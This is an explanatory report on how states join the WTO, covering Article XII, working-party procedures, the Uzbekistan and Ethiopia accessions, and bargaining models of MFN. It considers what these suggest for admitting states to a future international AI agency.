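# WTO accession as a model for admitting states to an international AI agency

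## Founders and later members of the WTO

Most of the world's governments agree on trade rules and settle disputes about them through the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its 166 members account for 98 per cent of world trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *World Trade Organization* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. A state that was not an original member can join only by negotiating its terms with the existing members. In this process, called accession, many states have accepted obligations that older members do not have.

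If a few states found an international AI agency and others apply later, someone will have to decide what the later applicants must promise and who may ask for those promises. The WTO has been making such decisions for thirty years, but its record is hard to follow without some knowledge of its members' obligations to one another.

### What members owe one another

The WTO grew out of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a treaty that 23 countries concluded in 1947 to help rebuild open trade after the Second World War. Its members then held successive rounds of talks, at first only about tariffs (taxes on imports) and later also about subsidies, product standards, services and intellectual property. The round that ran from 1986 to 1994 produced the WTO. Governments concluded the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization (WTO)* (1994) at Marrakesh in April 1994, and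 it took effect on 1 January 1995. The GATT's rules on goods remain in force as one of the WTO's agreements.

A WTO member's schedule contains many of its obligations to other members. It is a long list of products with a bound tariff for each, which is the most the member may charge. The tariff the member actually applies can be significantly lower, and the WTO's yearly statistics compare each economy's average bound and applied tariffs, according to Omnitrans' *WTO publishes the 2025 edition of World Tariff Profiles* (2026). A separate schedule for services sets out which markets the member opens to foreign firms and on what conditions.

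Suppose Norway has bound its tariff on bicycles at 10 per cent but charges only 6. It may raise the tariff to 10 per cent without giving other members grounds for complaint. Under the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, a member must also give every other member the best treatment it gives to any one country. If Norway agrees to charge only 4 per cent on Japanese bicycles, it must charge 4 per cent on bicycles from Brazil, India and every other member, even though they gave nothing in return. A country outside the WTO has no such claim, so Norway could charge any tariff on its bicycles.

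The most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule has exceptions, chiefly for free trade agreements and preferential treatment of developing countries. It is also under more strain than it has been for a long time. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Trade Representative now calls it "unsuitable" for the current era, and that the European Union supports reassessing it. But 72 per cent of the world's trade in goods still moves on MFN terms.

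Under the most-favoured-nation rule, a new member receives, on its first day, every tariff cut that existing members have made for one another since 1947. Those members see no reason to give it these benefits for nothing. This is the usual argument for requiring concessions from applicants, and it seems fair, but it doesn't establish how large the concessions should be.

A government that thinks another member has broken these obligations can bring a dispute, and a panel of independent experts rules on it. If the losing side does not comply, the winner can seek permission to withdraw trade benefits in return. The WTO's *Annual Report* (2025) says the experts base their rulings on the agreements and on "individual members' commitments". The second basis matters to a state that joined later because other members can hold it to a promise that no one else has made.

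The WTO's Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals in disputes between members, stopped functioning in 2019 because successive American administrations had blocked appointments to it. Canada, China, the European Union and some others have set up a substitute among themselves. Governments still brought 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

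### The ways in

The GATT's founders wrote the rules and exchanged tariff cuts with each other, without having to pass an entry review. Some of them were protectionist. *Joining the Club* (Davis and Wilf 2017), a study of who joined the trade regime and when, notes that India and Brazil were both members by 1948 but remained firmly protectionist. Later applicants could negotiate entry under the GATT's Article XXXIII, and the requirements for them were sometimes lenient too. Yugoslavia joined in 1966 as a socialist state that had not become a full market economy.

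Former colonies could join even more easily. Under Article XXVI:5(c) of the GATT, a territory to which a colonial power had applied the treaty could become a member in its own right once it ran its own trade policy and the colonial power sponsored its membership. It did not have to negotiate, and the other members did not vote. Davis and Wilf count 78 eligible countries, 64 of which joined this way.

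When the WTO replaced the GATT in 1995, Article XI of its founding agreement, reprinted in *Status of WTO Legal Instruments* (WTO, 2021), made existing GATT members and the European Communities eligible for original membership. They had to accept the whole new set of agreements and have their own schedules attached, but nobody first reviewed their trade laws and told them what to change. The WTO (2025) counts 128 original members in a notice on thirty years of accessions. Together with Davis and Wilf's figure of 64 former colonies, this suggests that about half of the original members had never negotiated their entry.

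The colonial route ended when the WTO was established. Of the former colonies that Davis and Wilf had enough data to include in their statistical analysis, 43 had used it. Another five had to negotiate like everyone else only because they applied after 1994.

Comoros illustrates how applying late can put a state at a disadvantage. This country of three islands off East Africa has about 850,000 people and exported $31 million of goods in 2023. It became independent from France in 1975 and seems to be the sort of state the old route was made for, but it did not apply until February 2007. It became the WTO's 165th member in August 2024, seventeen years later. Not all of that time was spent on hard bargaining, because the working party, the group of existing members that examines an applicant, first met only in December 2016. Still, a country in the same position in 1980 could have become a member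 without any working party.

### What Article XII leaves open

Everyone who has joined since 1995 has come in under Article XII of the founding agreement. It is very short. Any state, or any customs territory that runs its own external trade policy, may join "on terms to be agreed between it and the WTO", as *WTO Accessions*, an American guide to the process from early 2013, quotes it. (The words about customs territories are there so that an applicant need not be a recognised state. Taiwan joined in 2002 under the name Chinese Taipei.)

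The accession clause lists no conditions that an applicant must meet and sets no deadline. It also does not limit what incumbents may ask for, so they can request more than the WTO agreements already require of members. An applicant that has brought all its laws into line with those agreements still has no right to join, because the terms are whatever the two sides agree on. Although the rules allow a two-thirds majority of members to approve an accession, in practice both the working party and the full membership decide by consensus, so a single objection can hold up an accession.

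Some incumbents have certainly used this vagueness to demand more from applicants, but it can also work in an applicant's favour. Davis and Wilf argue that because the rules are so loose, members can credibly promise easy entry to countries they like and put obstacles in front of those they do not. On this view, the loose rules explain both Yugoslavia's entry and the long wait of some later applicants. In *专访世贸组织加入司司长押川舞香*, an interview for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Cheng (2026) asked Maika Oshikawa, the director of the WTO's accessions division, about new trade issues. Oshikawa answered that no single set of demands fits every applicant, and that the list depends on the applicant's circumstances and on what existing members care about.

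Oshikawa added that incumbents have always used accession talks to test new approaches, and that some members worry about side agreements entering the system this way. The worry makes sense given the state of the WTO's other negotiations. The members' last attempt at a broad new bargain, launched at Doha in 2001, ended in stalemate in 2015. They have reached separate agreements on customs procedures and fishing subsidies, but their duties to each other are mostly those of 1994. A member that wants new obligations from another government can get them much more easily from one that has not yet joined.

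A WTO-plus obligation is a duty that a new member accepts on joining and that goes beyond what the WTO agreements require of members in general, such as a promise to abolish export taxes that other members remain free to levy. A WTO-minus term gives the new member less protection than the agreements give others, for instance by letting importing countries use a harsher method to decide whether the new member's exporters are selling below a fair price.

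The WTO's database of accession commitments covers 38 members that joined under Article XII. Together with the 128 original members, they make up today's 166, so a little under a quarter of the membership negotiated entry after the founding. Most joined fairly early. *WTO Accessions* listed 29 of them by the start of 2013, and nine have joined since. No state joined between 2016 and 2024, when Comoros and Timor-Leste became members. China, which took fifteen years to join, and Russia, which took nineteen, are by far the largest economies among the 38.

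According to the WTO, another 22 applications were in progress in March 2026, eight of them from Africa. Some of these applications are old. Uzbekistan applied in December 1994, a few weeks before the WTO began operating, left its application inactive for fifteen years, and resumed it in 2020. In November 2026 it was still settling its last bilateral deals and its agricultural subsidies, the WTO (2026) reported after a visit by the chair of the working party on Uzbekistan's accession. Ethiopia, which has more than 130 million people, is also still not a member.

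The chapter *A reflection on accessions as the WTO turns twenty* credits accessions with extending the reach of trade rules and helping governments push through domestic reforms, but it also finds considerable room to make the process more transparent and fairer.

### An international AI agency

In this report, an international AI agency is a treaty body that sets rules for advanced AI and may check whether states follow them. It may be a new body or an existing one with new powers. This definition is deliberately narrow. *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, uses "international institution" for almost any arrangement between governments, including informal clubs such as the G7. It sorts the proposals into seven models, some of which would only assess the science or provide a place to talk. A scientific panel requires so little of participating states that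 terms of entry hardly matter. They start to matter when members must submit to limits or inspections, or when membership brings a benefit that outsiders do not get. The review also includes models of this kind, for enforcing standards or restrictions and for distributing access to the technology.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the existing body that comes up most readily as a model for such an agency. It helps states use nuclear power for peaceful purposes and sends inspectors to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. The review cites it as an example of an institution with a dual mandate. Some writers would rather extend the current AI work of existing bodies than found a new one. These bodies include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel.

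The review starts by setting out open design questions, including whether an AI body should be centralised, whether it should decide by consensus or by majority, and how it should update its mandate as the technology changes. It does not list how the body would admit states after its founding. No published proposal seems to apply WTO accession to an AI agency in any detail either, so any lessons for AI from the trade record are inferences from one field to another.

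Suppose five states with most of the world's advanced chips agree on limits to the training of AI models and on inspections to verify compliance. Three years later, a sixth state has the chips to train such models and wants to join. The founders might admit it under the existing rules, much as the GATT admitted former colonies. But if their treaty has a provision like Article XII, they could ask the newcomer for tighter limits or more inspectors than they accept themselves, and any one of them could hold out for a favour unrelated to AI. Knowing this, and having had no hand in writing the rules, the sixth state might decide not to apply.

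The comparison with trade becomes uncertain here because staying out has different consequences. A country outside the WTO mostly hurts itself. Davis and Wilf estimate, as an illustration, that if China had been allowed to join in 1989, its trade by 2001 might have been more than twice its actual level. Applicants put up with the terms to avoid that sort of loss. A state that stays outside an AI agency and trains whatever models it likes could endanger the members, who may want it in the agency more than it wants to join.

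## How a working party examines an applicant

The stages an applicant must go through come from a note that the WTO Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff, drew up soon after the WTO opened in 1995. Article XII itself contains no procedure. *The accession process* (Hussain, 2012) traces the note to how the GATT handled its own applicants.

The work runs on two tracks, often at the same time. On the multilateral track, the whole working party examines the applicant's laws and policies and negotiates over which must change. On the bilateral track, individual members bargain with the applicant over market access, meaning the tariffs it may charge on their goods and the services it will open to their firms. Uzbekistan is a useful case to follow because it has been through most of the stages but has not yet finished.

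### From the application to the memorandum

A government that wants to join applies in writing to the WTO. The General Council, on which all members sit, decides by consensus whether to set up a working party, according to *WTO Accessions*. The council also sets the working party's task. When Chinese Taipei applied to the GATT in 1992, the task was to examine the application and submit recommendations, "which may include a draft Protocol of Accession", as WTO records show. The GATT council's chairman added a political condition before the examination began, that China's protocol should come before Chinese Taipei's.

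Getting a working party is a formality for most applicants. Uzbekistan applied on 8 December 1994 and had one thirteen days later, but Syria applied in October 2001 and did not get one until May 2010. *Introduction to Memorandum on the Foreign Trade Regime (MFTR)*, a set of training slides by a WTO legal officer (Varyanik, 2020), gives these dates. Any member can stop an application at this stage by objecting, as the United States did for years with Iran's.

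The working party needs a chair, usually a member's ambassador in Geneva. The WTO (2021) reported that thirteen working parties had a chair at the end of 2020 and ten did not, though some of those ten were for applicants that had submitted nothing to discuss. Four chairs had resigned that year. A chair runs the meetings, consults members and the applicant in private, and may visit the applicant's capital, but cannot impose terms. Kull (2015), in *Facilitating accessions*, attributes the length of most accessions to the domestic reforms they require, and a foreign ambassador can do little to speed those up.

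The applicant does the first major piece of work, a memorandum on the foreign trade regime that must describe its entire trade policy. The standard outline starts with monetary policy, price controls, privatisation and the powers of each branch of government, then covers customs, subsidies, food safety, patents and services. According to Varyanik, a typical memorandum has about 300 paragraphs and 30 annexes, and the applicant sends its tariff schedule and trade laws with it. No single ministry has all this information, so the government needs a team that can get answers from the different ministries.

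Some applicants stall at this point. Equatorial Guinea applied in 2007 and had a working party by February 2008, but its trade minister handed over the memorandum only in December 2022, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), so the working party had nothing to examine for almost fifteen years. Uzbekistan took nearly four years to submit its memorandum, in October 1998, and had to submit a new one in July 2019 before it could resume its accession.

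### From questions to promises

Members send the applicant written questions about the memorandum, and the applicant replies in writing. A member might ask which agency licenses medicine imports and what it charges. The member might then request the regulation, and perhaps complain that the fee exceeds the cost of the service, which WTO rules forbid.

Varyanik says applicants normally receive 100 to 200 questions, but about two-thirds of the completed accessions in the same slides drew more than 200. Chinese Taipei received 38, Russia 395 and Viet Nam 1,751. Uzbekistan had received 3,798 by the end of 2020, more than twice as many as any other applicant. It had submitted two memoranda, twenty-one years apart, which may partly explain the high number.

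An applicant submits supporting documents with its answers. In 2023, before the working party's seventh meeting, Uzbekistan sent it a revised list of state-owned enterprises, a draft notification of its subsidies, new tables of farm support and a revised legislative action plan, according to an Uzbek statement published by the WTO (2023).

A legislative action plan sets out which laws the applicant will pass or amend to comply with WTO rules, and when. Members also ask for the bills and comment on them before they become law. In July 2026 Uzbekistan sent members bills on anti-dumping duties, countervailing duties and safeguards that it had revised to take account of their objections, according to the news site UZ24's *O‘zbekiston JSTga a’zolikni 2026-yilda yakunlashni rejalashtirmoqda*. An accession can stall at this stage if the parliament is slow to pass a law that the government has promised.

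After some rounds of questions and answers, the Secretariat condenses them into a factual summary, which contains no promises. Once members think they know enough, the Secretariat writes the elements of a report and then a full draft report of the working party. For each topic, the draft describes the applicant's current practice, members' concerns about it and the applicant's reply.

Many topics in the working party's report end with a commitment paragraph, a numbered promise that binds the applicant once it joins. A paragraph on state-owned enterprises, for instance, might commit the government to letting them buy and sell on commercial terms. Since the working party adopts its report by consensus, a single member can block adoption over the wording of one paragraph.

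The Secretariat has no vote, but it writes the drafts and trains the applicant's officials. To help Uzbekistan prepare for the working party's fourteenth meeting, it arranged a five-day workshop in Tashkent on subsidies and state trading. According to a WTO listing, the programme included the commitments that earlier applicants had made on those subjects. An applicant can use these precedents to learn what others avoided, and members can use them to judge what they have a fair chance of getting.

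### Market access and the schedules

On the bilateral track, the applicant makes an initial offer on tariffs and services, interested members ask for more, and each of them eventually signs an agreement with the applicant. No rule sets the number of agreements. Ethiopia has opened talks with 17 members, and Uzbekistan had signed 34 agreements by July 2026.

The Secretariat merges the signed agreements into one draft schedule for goods and another for services. If Japan has obtained a 10 per cent tariff on a product and Australia 5 per cent, the schedule lists 5 per cent, which applies to every member under the MFN rule. The members that signed agreements then check that the drafts contain their terms, a step called technical verification. The WTO (2026) reported that the Secretariat will start merging Ethiopia's agreements only after it has received all of them, so one unfinished deal can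 hold up the schedules.

The European Union's deal with Uzbekistan, concluded on 24 October 2025, is an example of such an agreement. Uzbekistan will bind every tariff in its goods schedule, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision establishing the position to be taken* (2026). The final bound rates in its offer to the EU have a trade-weighted average of about 4.5 per cent. Most will apply from the day Uzbekistan joins, and the rest within three or five years. Uzbekistan will also open many services, including banking, insurance, telecommunications and higher education.

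The same deal lists the export duties that Uzbekistan may charge, which run from 5 to 80 per cent on metals and scrap. Whether a state may tax its exports at all seems more a question of rules than of market access, but the European Union settled part of it bilaterally, so the two tracks overlap. Farm subsidies do not fit neatly into either track. A smaller group of interested members usually negotiates those with the applicant, in what the WTO calls plurilateral talks.

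### Approval by consensus

When both tracks are complete, the working party adopts the accession package: its report, the two schedules, a draft decision and a draft protocol of accession. The General Council or the Ministerial Conference, a meeting of trade ministers held at least every two years, must then approve the package. After that, the applicant has to ratify the terms at home, where a parliament can still reject them. Membership begins thirty days after the WTO receives the ratification. The General Council approved the packages for Laos and Tajikistan in October and December 2012, and both were members by the following March.

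Besides the two-thirds vote in Article XII, the founding agreement has a general voting clause, *Article IX Decision-Making*, under which members are to vote on a matter when they cannot reach consensus. But *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* (Van den Bossche, 2025) finds very few votes in thirty years. One was on Ecuador's accession, in August 1995. That November the General Council agreed to seek consensus on accessions and to vote only if that failed.

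Van den Bossche, a former chair of the WTO's Appellate Body, thinks members have good reasons for avoiding votes. Consensus gives small countries an equal voice, at least in theory, and governments are unlikely to comply with majority decisions that go against their vital interests. Compliance matters for accessions too, because a member that lost the vote would still owe the newcomer MFN treatment. (It could escape this by refusing to apply the WTO agreements to the newcomer at all, but only if it gave notice before the approval.)

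Members also have a practical reason to decide by consensus, which is probably the easier test for an uncontroversial applicant. Article XII requires a two-thirds majority of all members, so 111 of the 166 would have to vote in favour, and every absent member would in effect count against the applicant. Consensus requires only that no member present at the meeting formally objects, as the South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026) sets out. A member with no interest in the applicant, or with no delegate in the room, therefore does not block the decision.

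Admission is much harder for a controversial applicant, since any member can block it for any reason. Members used to expect one another to object only when a vital national interest was at stake, but that restraint has weakened. In 2024 India blocked 126 other members from adding an investment agreement to the WTO's rules, although the agreement would have placed no obligations on India. Van den Bossche attributes the refusal to unrelated grievances. A group of members led by Singapore has since proposed a pledge of "responsible consensus". The African, Caribbean and Pacific countries reject any such limit on the veto because they regard it as protection for the smallest members. Applicants have no say in that dispute, and a member could block an applicant over an unrelated grievance just as easily.

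### Uzbekistan and Ethiopia in 2026

Uzbekistan's accession formally resumed in July 2020, with the working party's fourth meeting. The fifth was in June 2022. The eighth came six months after the seventh, and the chair at the time took the shorter interval as a sign that the work was speeding up, the Tashkent Times reported. Uzbekistan finished bilateral talks with 11 countries in 2025, according to the Government of Uzbekistan's *Progress of Uzbekistan’s accession to the World Trade Organization reviewed* (2026). By the thirteenth meeting, on 27 and 28 July 2026, it had signed 34 bilateral agreements, most recently with India, and had deposited 31 of them with the Secretariat. It finished its talks with Kazakhstan in October, according to the Russian news agency Prime.

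The European Commission had thought that ministers might approve the whole package at their conference in Cameroon in March 2026. They did not, and the main reason seems to be that much more work remained on the multilateral track. By early October the working party had agreed on nine commitment paragraphs, the state news agency UzA reported in *Jahon savdo tashkilotiga a’zolik jarayoni bo‘yicha muzokaralar davom etmoqda* (2026). The two sides were still working on the wording of promises about state-owned enterprises, prices, subsidies, investment measures and exclusive rights, some of which deeply affect how the government runs the economy.

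Members also continue to ask questions. Uzbekistan answered more than 200 at its two meetings in 2025 and more than 400 at its two meetings in 2026, according to the government and to UzA's *JSTga aʼzo böliş* (2026). After the July meeting, members sent more than 150 written questions. The official figures are hard to reconcile with the account of Uzbekistan's chief negotiator, Azizbek Urunov, who told the July meeting that the number of questions had fallen and took this as a sign that members' concerns were being met.

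Legislation is one of two obstacles that stand out. Uzbekistan says it has brought more than 190 legal acts into line with WTO rules, and in May it set up a single committee for food safety. But in July members complained that it was adopting some laws too slowly. They also wanted to know more about its currency regulation, import procedures and competition policy.

The other is agricultural support, where Uzbekistan wants the threshold for developing countries. WTO rules let a developing country spend up to 10 per cent of the value of its farm production on trade-distorting subsidies without counting them towards its limit. This *de minimis* threshold is 5 per cent for a developed country. In July Urunov expected to settle the remaining differences with the Cairns Group, a coalition of farm exporters, without much trouble. They were still open in November, when the working party's chair,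 Ambassador Sung-yo Choi of South Korea, went to Tashkent on the first visit by a chair since the process resumed. Much of a chair's job is pressing individual ministries, and Choi went through the outstanding laws with the first deputy minister of justice and farm support with a deputy minister of finance. The WTO reported afterwards that agreement on both would be key to finishing the package.

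Uzbekistan had aimed to complete its accession in 2026. In July Choi still hoped to hold the fourteenth meeting in late autumn, but by November the date depended on progress. On 2 December *Germaniya Özbekistonning JSTga kirişini qöllaydi, hamkorlikni kengaytiradi* (2026), from the state news agency UzA, reported that Urunov's side had told the German ambassador that the talks were in their final stage. According to Trend's *Uzbekistan, EU outline steps to advance trade and investment cooperation* (2026), Uzbek and EU officials discussed the accession again in Tashkent the next day but announced no new deal on it.

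Ethiopia is further behind. It applied in January 2003, submitted its memorandum four years later, and resumed work in January 2020 after eight years of inactivity. By its working party's eighth meeting, on 9 and 10 November 2026, it had signed 11 of its 17 bilateral agreements. It has reviewed more than 460 legal instruments, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Advances WTO Accession Negotiations At Eighth Working Party Meeting in Geneva* (2026). Its reforms of export taxes and intellectual property law are unfinished.

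Although a new Ethiopian government had taken office only the month before, the trade minister, Yasmin Wohabrebbi Saeed, told members that accession had the highest priority and that membership would be a binding anchor for reforms, "guarding against policy reversal". A government that wants to bind its successors may accept demands it would otherwise resist. After the meeting, the Secretariat was to revise and shorten the draft report, and members had until 8 December to send their next questions.

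## The bilateral deals and who gains from them

Uzbekistan has promised tariff cuts in 34 bilateral agreements, but none binds it yet. A bilateral accession deal takes effect only through the schedules in the accession package, so it lapses if the application fails. Bond, Ching and Lai (2003), in *The Role of MFN in WTO Accession*, give the example of China's agreement with the United States at the end of 1999, which depended on China's joining the WTO. An applicant that reaches agreement with 33 members but fails with the 34th therefore gets nothing in return for its 33 deals.

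Any member can ask the applicant for bilateral talks, and its requests depend mostly on what its firms sell. A member with few exports to the applicant can leave the bargaining to others, since it will receive every tariff cut they obtain. The WTO's handbook on reading schedules says that a schedule lists the members that may have "paid" for a concession that all members enjoy. In an ordinary trade round, members obtain such concessions by cutting a tariff of their own, but in accession talks existing members usually give nothing new in return.

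The economists Bond, Ching and Lai argue that the accession procedure favours applicants, although an applicant's position seems very weak. Dozens of members bargain with it one after another, and each holds a veto. Each can also make the terms worse, because the merged schedule lists the lowest tariff obtained for each product. Later talks can therefore lower a tariff that the applicant has already settled with another member, but they cannot raise it.

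### The Bond–Ching–Lai model

Bond and colleagues model two members and an applicant that trade three goods. Each country imports one good and exports the other two, so the two members compete to sell the same good to the applicant. The members are equal in size, like the United States and the European Union, while the applicant may be smaller. When the applicant joins, it gets the tariff that the members charge each other, which it cannot negotiate. The talks cover the applicant's own tariffs and a transfer from the applicant to each member. Bond and colleagues suggest thinking of the transfer as concessions on other matters, such as patents or foreign investment.

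The applicant bargains with one member at a time, and each member knows what the previous one obtained. Every member has to agree. If any of the talks fail, the members keep their low tariff for each other, but each charges the applicant whatever tariff suits it best, and the applicant does the same to them. The surplus is the total gain to all the countries compared with this no-deal outcome.

The model uses Nash bargaining, a standard rule for predicting how two sides will divide a gain. Under this rule, they choose the terms that maximise the product of their gains over the no-deal outcome. If they have equal bargaining power and can transfer money to each other without loss, they split the gain equally.

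Suppose there are three members and the surplus is 120 (in billions of dollars). Under the MFN rule, if one member obtains a gain of *x*, the other two also obtain *x*, and the applicant keeps 120 − 3*x*. The product of the two parties' gains in any one negotiation is *x*(120 − 3*x*), which is largest when *x* is 20. Each member then gets 20 and the applicant gets 60, for a product of 1,200. If all four got 30, the product would be only 900. With *N* members, the applicant gets half the surplus and each member gets 1/(2*N*) of it.

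The applicant does so well because any concession it makes to one member also benefits others, so giving one member another dollar costs it three. A government considering a lower beef tariff for Australia must also count what its farmers would lose to Brazil and the United States. That gives it a good reason to refuse, and the Australians know it. The incumbents' concessions don't multiply in this way, because they only extend existing tariffs to one more country.

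Bond and colleagues compare the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule to a shop that guarantees every customer the lowest price it gives to anyone. The guarantee makes each discount so costly that the shop gives fewer of them.

Without MFN, the applicant can give each member something different, and the order of the talks matters. The result is easiest to find by starting with the last negotiation, in which the third member and the applicant split whatever is left equally. The second member, knowing this, takes half of what the first leaves. If the first member takes *X*, the applicant therefore gets a quarter of the remainder, or (120 − *X*)/4. The product of their two shares, *X*(120 − *X*)/4, is largest when *X* is 60, so the members get 60, 30 and 15, and the applicant gets 15.

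Each dollar the applicant gives the first member now costs the applicant only 25 cents, because the later members would have taken the other 75, so it gives in easily. With *N* members, their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the applicant gets 1/2^*N*, the same as the last member. If 34 members bargained this way, the applicant would keep about one seventeen-billionth of the surplus. That figure is absurd as a forecast, but it shows how much the applicant in the model depends on MFN.

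The paper also considers a single negotiation among all the parties. Nash's rule then gives each an equal share, so the applicant does better than it would without MFN but worse than it would in separate talks with MFN.

| Share of a surplus of 120 | Separate talks with MFN | Separate talks without MFN | One joint negotiation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicant | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| First member | 20 | 60 | 30 |
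| Second member | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Third member | 20 | 15 | 30 |

The surplus would also be smaller without MFN. The last member and the applicant would suit themselves and set the applicant's tariff on that member's goods too low, ignoring the harm to exporters in the countries that had already signed. The applicant's tariff on the first member's goods would end up too high. MFN prevents this by requiring the applicant to charge every member the same tariff. The applicant's 15 in the table is therefore an overestimate, because there would be less than 120 to share.

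Incumbents keep the MFN rule even though it works against them in accession talks. Bond and colleagues argue that they do so because MFN governs the whole WTO and accession terms become part of WTO law, so incumbents could hardly exempt the newcomer's concessions from it.

### What applicants have conceded

In a trade round, a government with a large market can open it only if others open theirs. Pelc, a political scientist, argues in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (2011) that accession talks suspend this reciprocity. Existing members make demands that serve their exporters, and the applicant cannot demand new market access in return. A valuable market therefore attracts more demands without giving the applicant more bargaining power.

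Reciprocity has a fairly exact meaning in trade economics. Bown, Caliendo and colleagues (2025), in *Reciprocity and the Labor Market Effects of Trade Liberalization*, describe it as mutual changes in trade policy after which a country's imports and exports change by roughly equal amounts. They show that a large economy, or one that is relatively closed to trade, can satisfy the rule with a smaller tariff cut than a small and open one. If accession terms followed reciprocity, big applicants could expect to make smaller cuts. Pelc concludes, however, that countries with more to offer must give more.

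Pelc compared the commitments of eighteen countries that had recently joined the WTO, product by product, using the six-digit customs codes that distinguish about 5,000 kinds of goods. He used regressions to estimate how much deeper a commitment was when the industry imported more, holding constant the country's tariff before it joined and national characteristics such as income. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Pelc reported that countries and industries that relied more on imports had to accept considerably tighter commitments.

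*How multiple imputation makes a difference* re-analyzes almost every quantitative study published in international and comparative political economy over five years and reproduces the main estimates. In a regression with 89,609 observations, the coefficient on the logarithm of an industry's imports is 0.31, with a standard error of 0.09. The effect is clearly distinguishable from zero but seems small. If the depth of a commitment is measured in percentage points of tariff, as seems likely, doubling an industry's imports adds only about 0.2 points, and an industry with a hundred times the imports of another would face a commitment about 1.4 points deeper.

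Other factors mattered more to the depth of a country's commitments. Each additional point of tariff before accession was associated with commitments about half a point deeper. China's commitments were 19 points deeper than its other characteristics would predict. Countries that joined in later years also accepted deeper commitments, while those that negotiated for longer accepted shallower ones.

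The size of an applicant's whole economy has no clear effect in the same regression. The coefficient on the logarithm of GDP is 0.5, with a standard error of 0.9, and eighteen countries are too few for a precise estimate. Pelc's data are therefore better evidence about which industries an applicant must open than about whether large countries concede more overall. China is a strong example of a large country conceding more, but it is only one case.

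Pelc also found that middle-income countries got the strictest terms, because incumbents demanded less of the poorest applicants and the richest had the expertise to bargain well. More democratic applicants opened their markets more overall but resisted harder in key industries.

The re-analysis repeated the regression after filling in missing data by multiple imputation, a method that estimates each missing value several times from the rest of the data. With 315,385 observations, the effect of imports on legal commitments rose from 0.31 to 0.54. But the effect of imports on the tariff cuts countries later made fell from 0.43 to 0.15 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

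Pelc may still be right. Eighteen countries and about 5,000 products make around 90,000 combinations, so the original regression probably covered nearly all of them, and the additional rows may well concern other countries. Arel-Bundock and Pelc also show that dropping incomplete observations need not bias a regression if it controls for whatever determines which data are missing. Either way, the result for legal commitments, which are what the bilateral talks produce, holds.

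### Concessions and shares of the surplus

Both Pelc and Bond et al. start from the fact that an accession does not reopen the incumbents' tariffs. Pelc concludes that the applicant has nothing to trade with, while Bond et al. conclude that only the applicant's concessions multiply, so it resists making them. These views can both hold, though they seem to contradict each other, because Pelc measures how deeply an applicant commits to opening its markets, whereas Bond et al.'s model predicts its share of the total gain. An applicant could make very deep cuts and still receive half of a large surplus.

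In the worked example in Bond and colleagues' appendix, tariff cuts are deeper where imports are larger. Let *x* be the amount of a good that each exporting country has, *y* the amount that the importer has, and *c* the transport cost. The importer's government gives its own producers a weight of *α*, greater than 1. An agreement cuts the importer's tariff by (*x* − *αy* − *c*)/4. Under free trade, the importer would buy (*x* − *y* − *c*)/3 from each exporter. Both numbers rise with *x* and fall with *y*, so the cuts are deepest on the goods it would import most. Pelc found roughly this pattern across products, and here it occurs in a model where the applicant keeps half of the surplus.

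*What Do Trade Negotiators Negotiate About?* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2006) considers two theories of what trade talks are for, one of which is the terms-of-trade theory. A country that buys a great deal of a good can push down its world price by taxing imports of it, so foreign sellers bear part of the tax. Trade agreements let governments stop doing this to one another. On this theory, big importers should cut their tariffs most because those tariffs did the most harm to other countries, whether or not anyone took advantage of the importers.

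A country that cuts its tariffs also gains, since its consumers and firms get cheaper imports. Allee and Scalera (2012), in *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations*, argue that the more a state has to change to join, the more it benefits. In their regressions, countries that had gone through a rigorous accession traded more, while those that had joined automatically showed no clear gain. Governments that were already opening their economies may have been readier to accept a rigorous accession, so the terms may not explain all of the difference. Still, adding up an applicant's concessions is a poor way to judge whether it got a bad deal.

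A better way is to estimate what the concessions did to incomes. Bown and colleagues did this for China by comparing its tariff cuts with those the rest of the WTO was making at the same time under the 1994 agreements. China had said it wanted a balance between rights and obligations, but it cut its tariffs by more than reciprocity required. As a result, real incomes in the United States and the rest of the world were higher than under a reciprocal deal. The extra cuts also increased the movement of American workers between jobs by about as much as the United States' own tariff cuts did.

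China therefore gave the incumbents more than an even exchange would have required, as Pelc would expect. How much more depends on whether a new member has to match only the incumbents' latest cuts or all the cuts they have made since the GATT began, a question Bown and colleagues raise. China's cuts would look less excessive when compared with the full history. The comparison with reciprocity also does not establish China's share of the surplus, which depends on how China would have fared without a deal.

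### Which assumptions matter

If applicants really do get less than half, the model's most likely error is its assumption of equal bargaining power. Nash's rule can allow for unequal power by giving more weight to one side's gain. If each member's gain has a weight of 3/4 and the applicant's has a weight of 1/4, the applicant and each of the three members get 30 of the 120, even with MFN. In general, the applicant's share under MFN equals its weight, so the original result of half follows directly from assuming equal power.

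The model assumes that both sides are equally patient, but waiting usually hurts an applicant more than an incumbent with little trade at stake. *Strategic Delaying and Concessions Extraction in Accession Negotiations* (2013) argues that some members join working parties so that they can delay entry or extract concessions. Pelc's point about the bargaining expertise of rich countries also suggests that bargaining power varies among applicants. MFN would still protect a weak applicant, though. With the same unequal weights and no MFN, the applicant would keep less than 2 of the 120.

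The model's transfers also look unrealistic because they work like cash, with the member receiving in full whatever the applicant gives up. Few real concessions are like that. An applicant may lose much more from a new patent law than any foreign firm gains. But removing transfers widens the gap between the model and Pelc's account, at least in the case Bond and colleagues calculated. With three identical countries, the applicant's share of the surplus was more than eight times that of either member, or over 80 per cent. The surplus might also shrink without transfers, since an applicant that bargains hard over tariffs may keep them too high.

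Side deals are a more promising explanation. In the model, every transfer goes to all members, but MFN covers only trade concessions. If an incumbent wants an airbase, a pipeline or a border arrangement like the one Russia agreed with Georgia before joining the WTO, the applicant can give it to that incumbent alone. The applicant then has to provide the favour only once, which removes its best reason for refusing.

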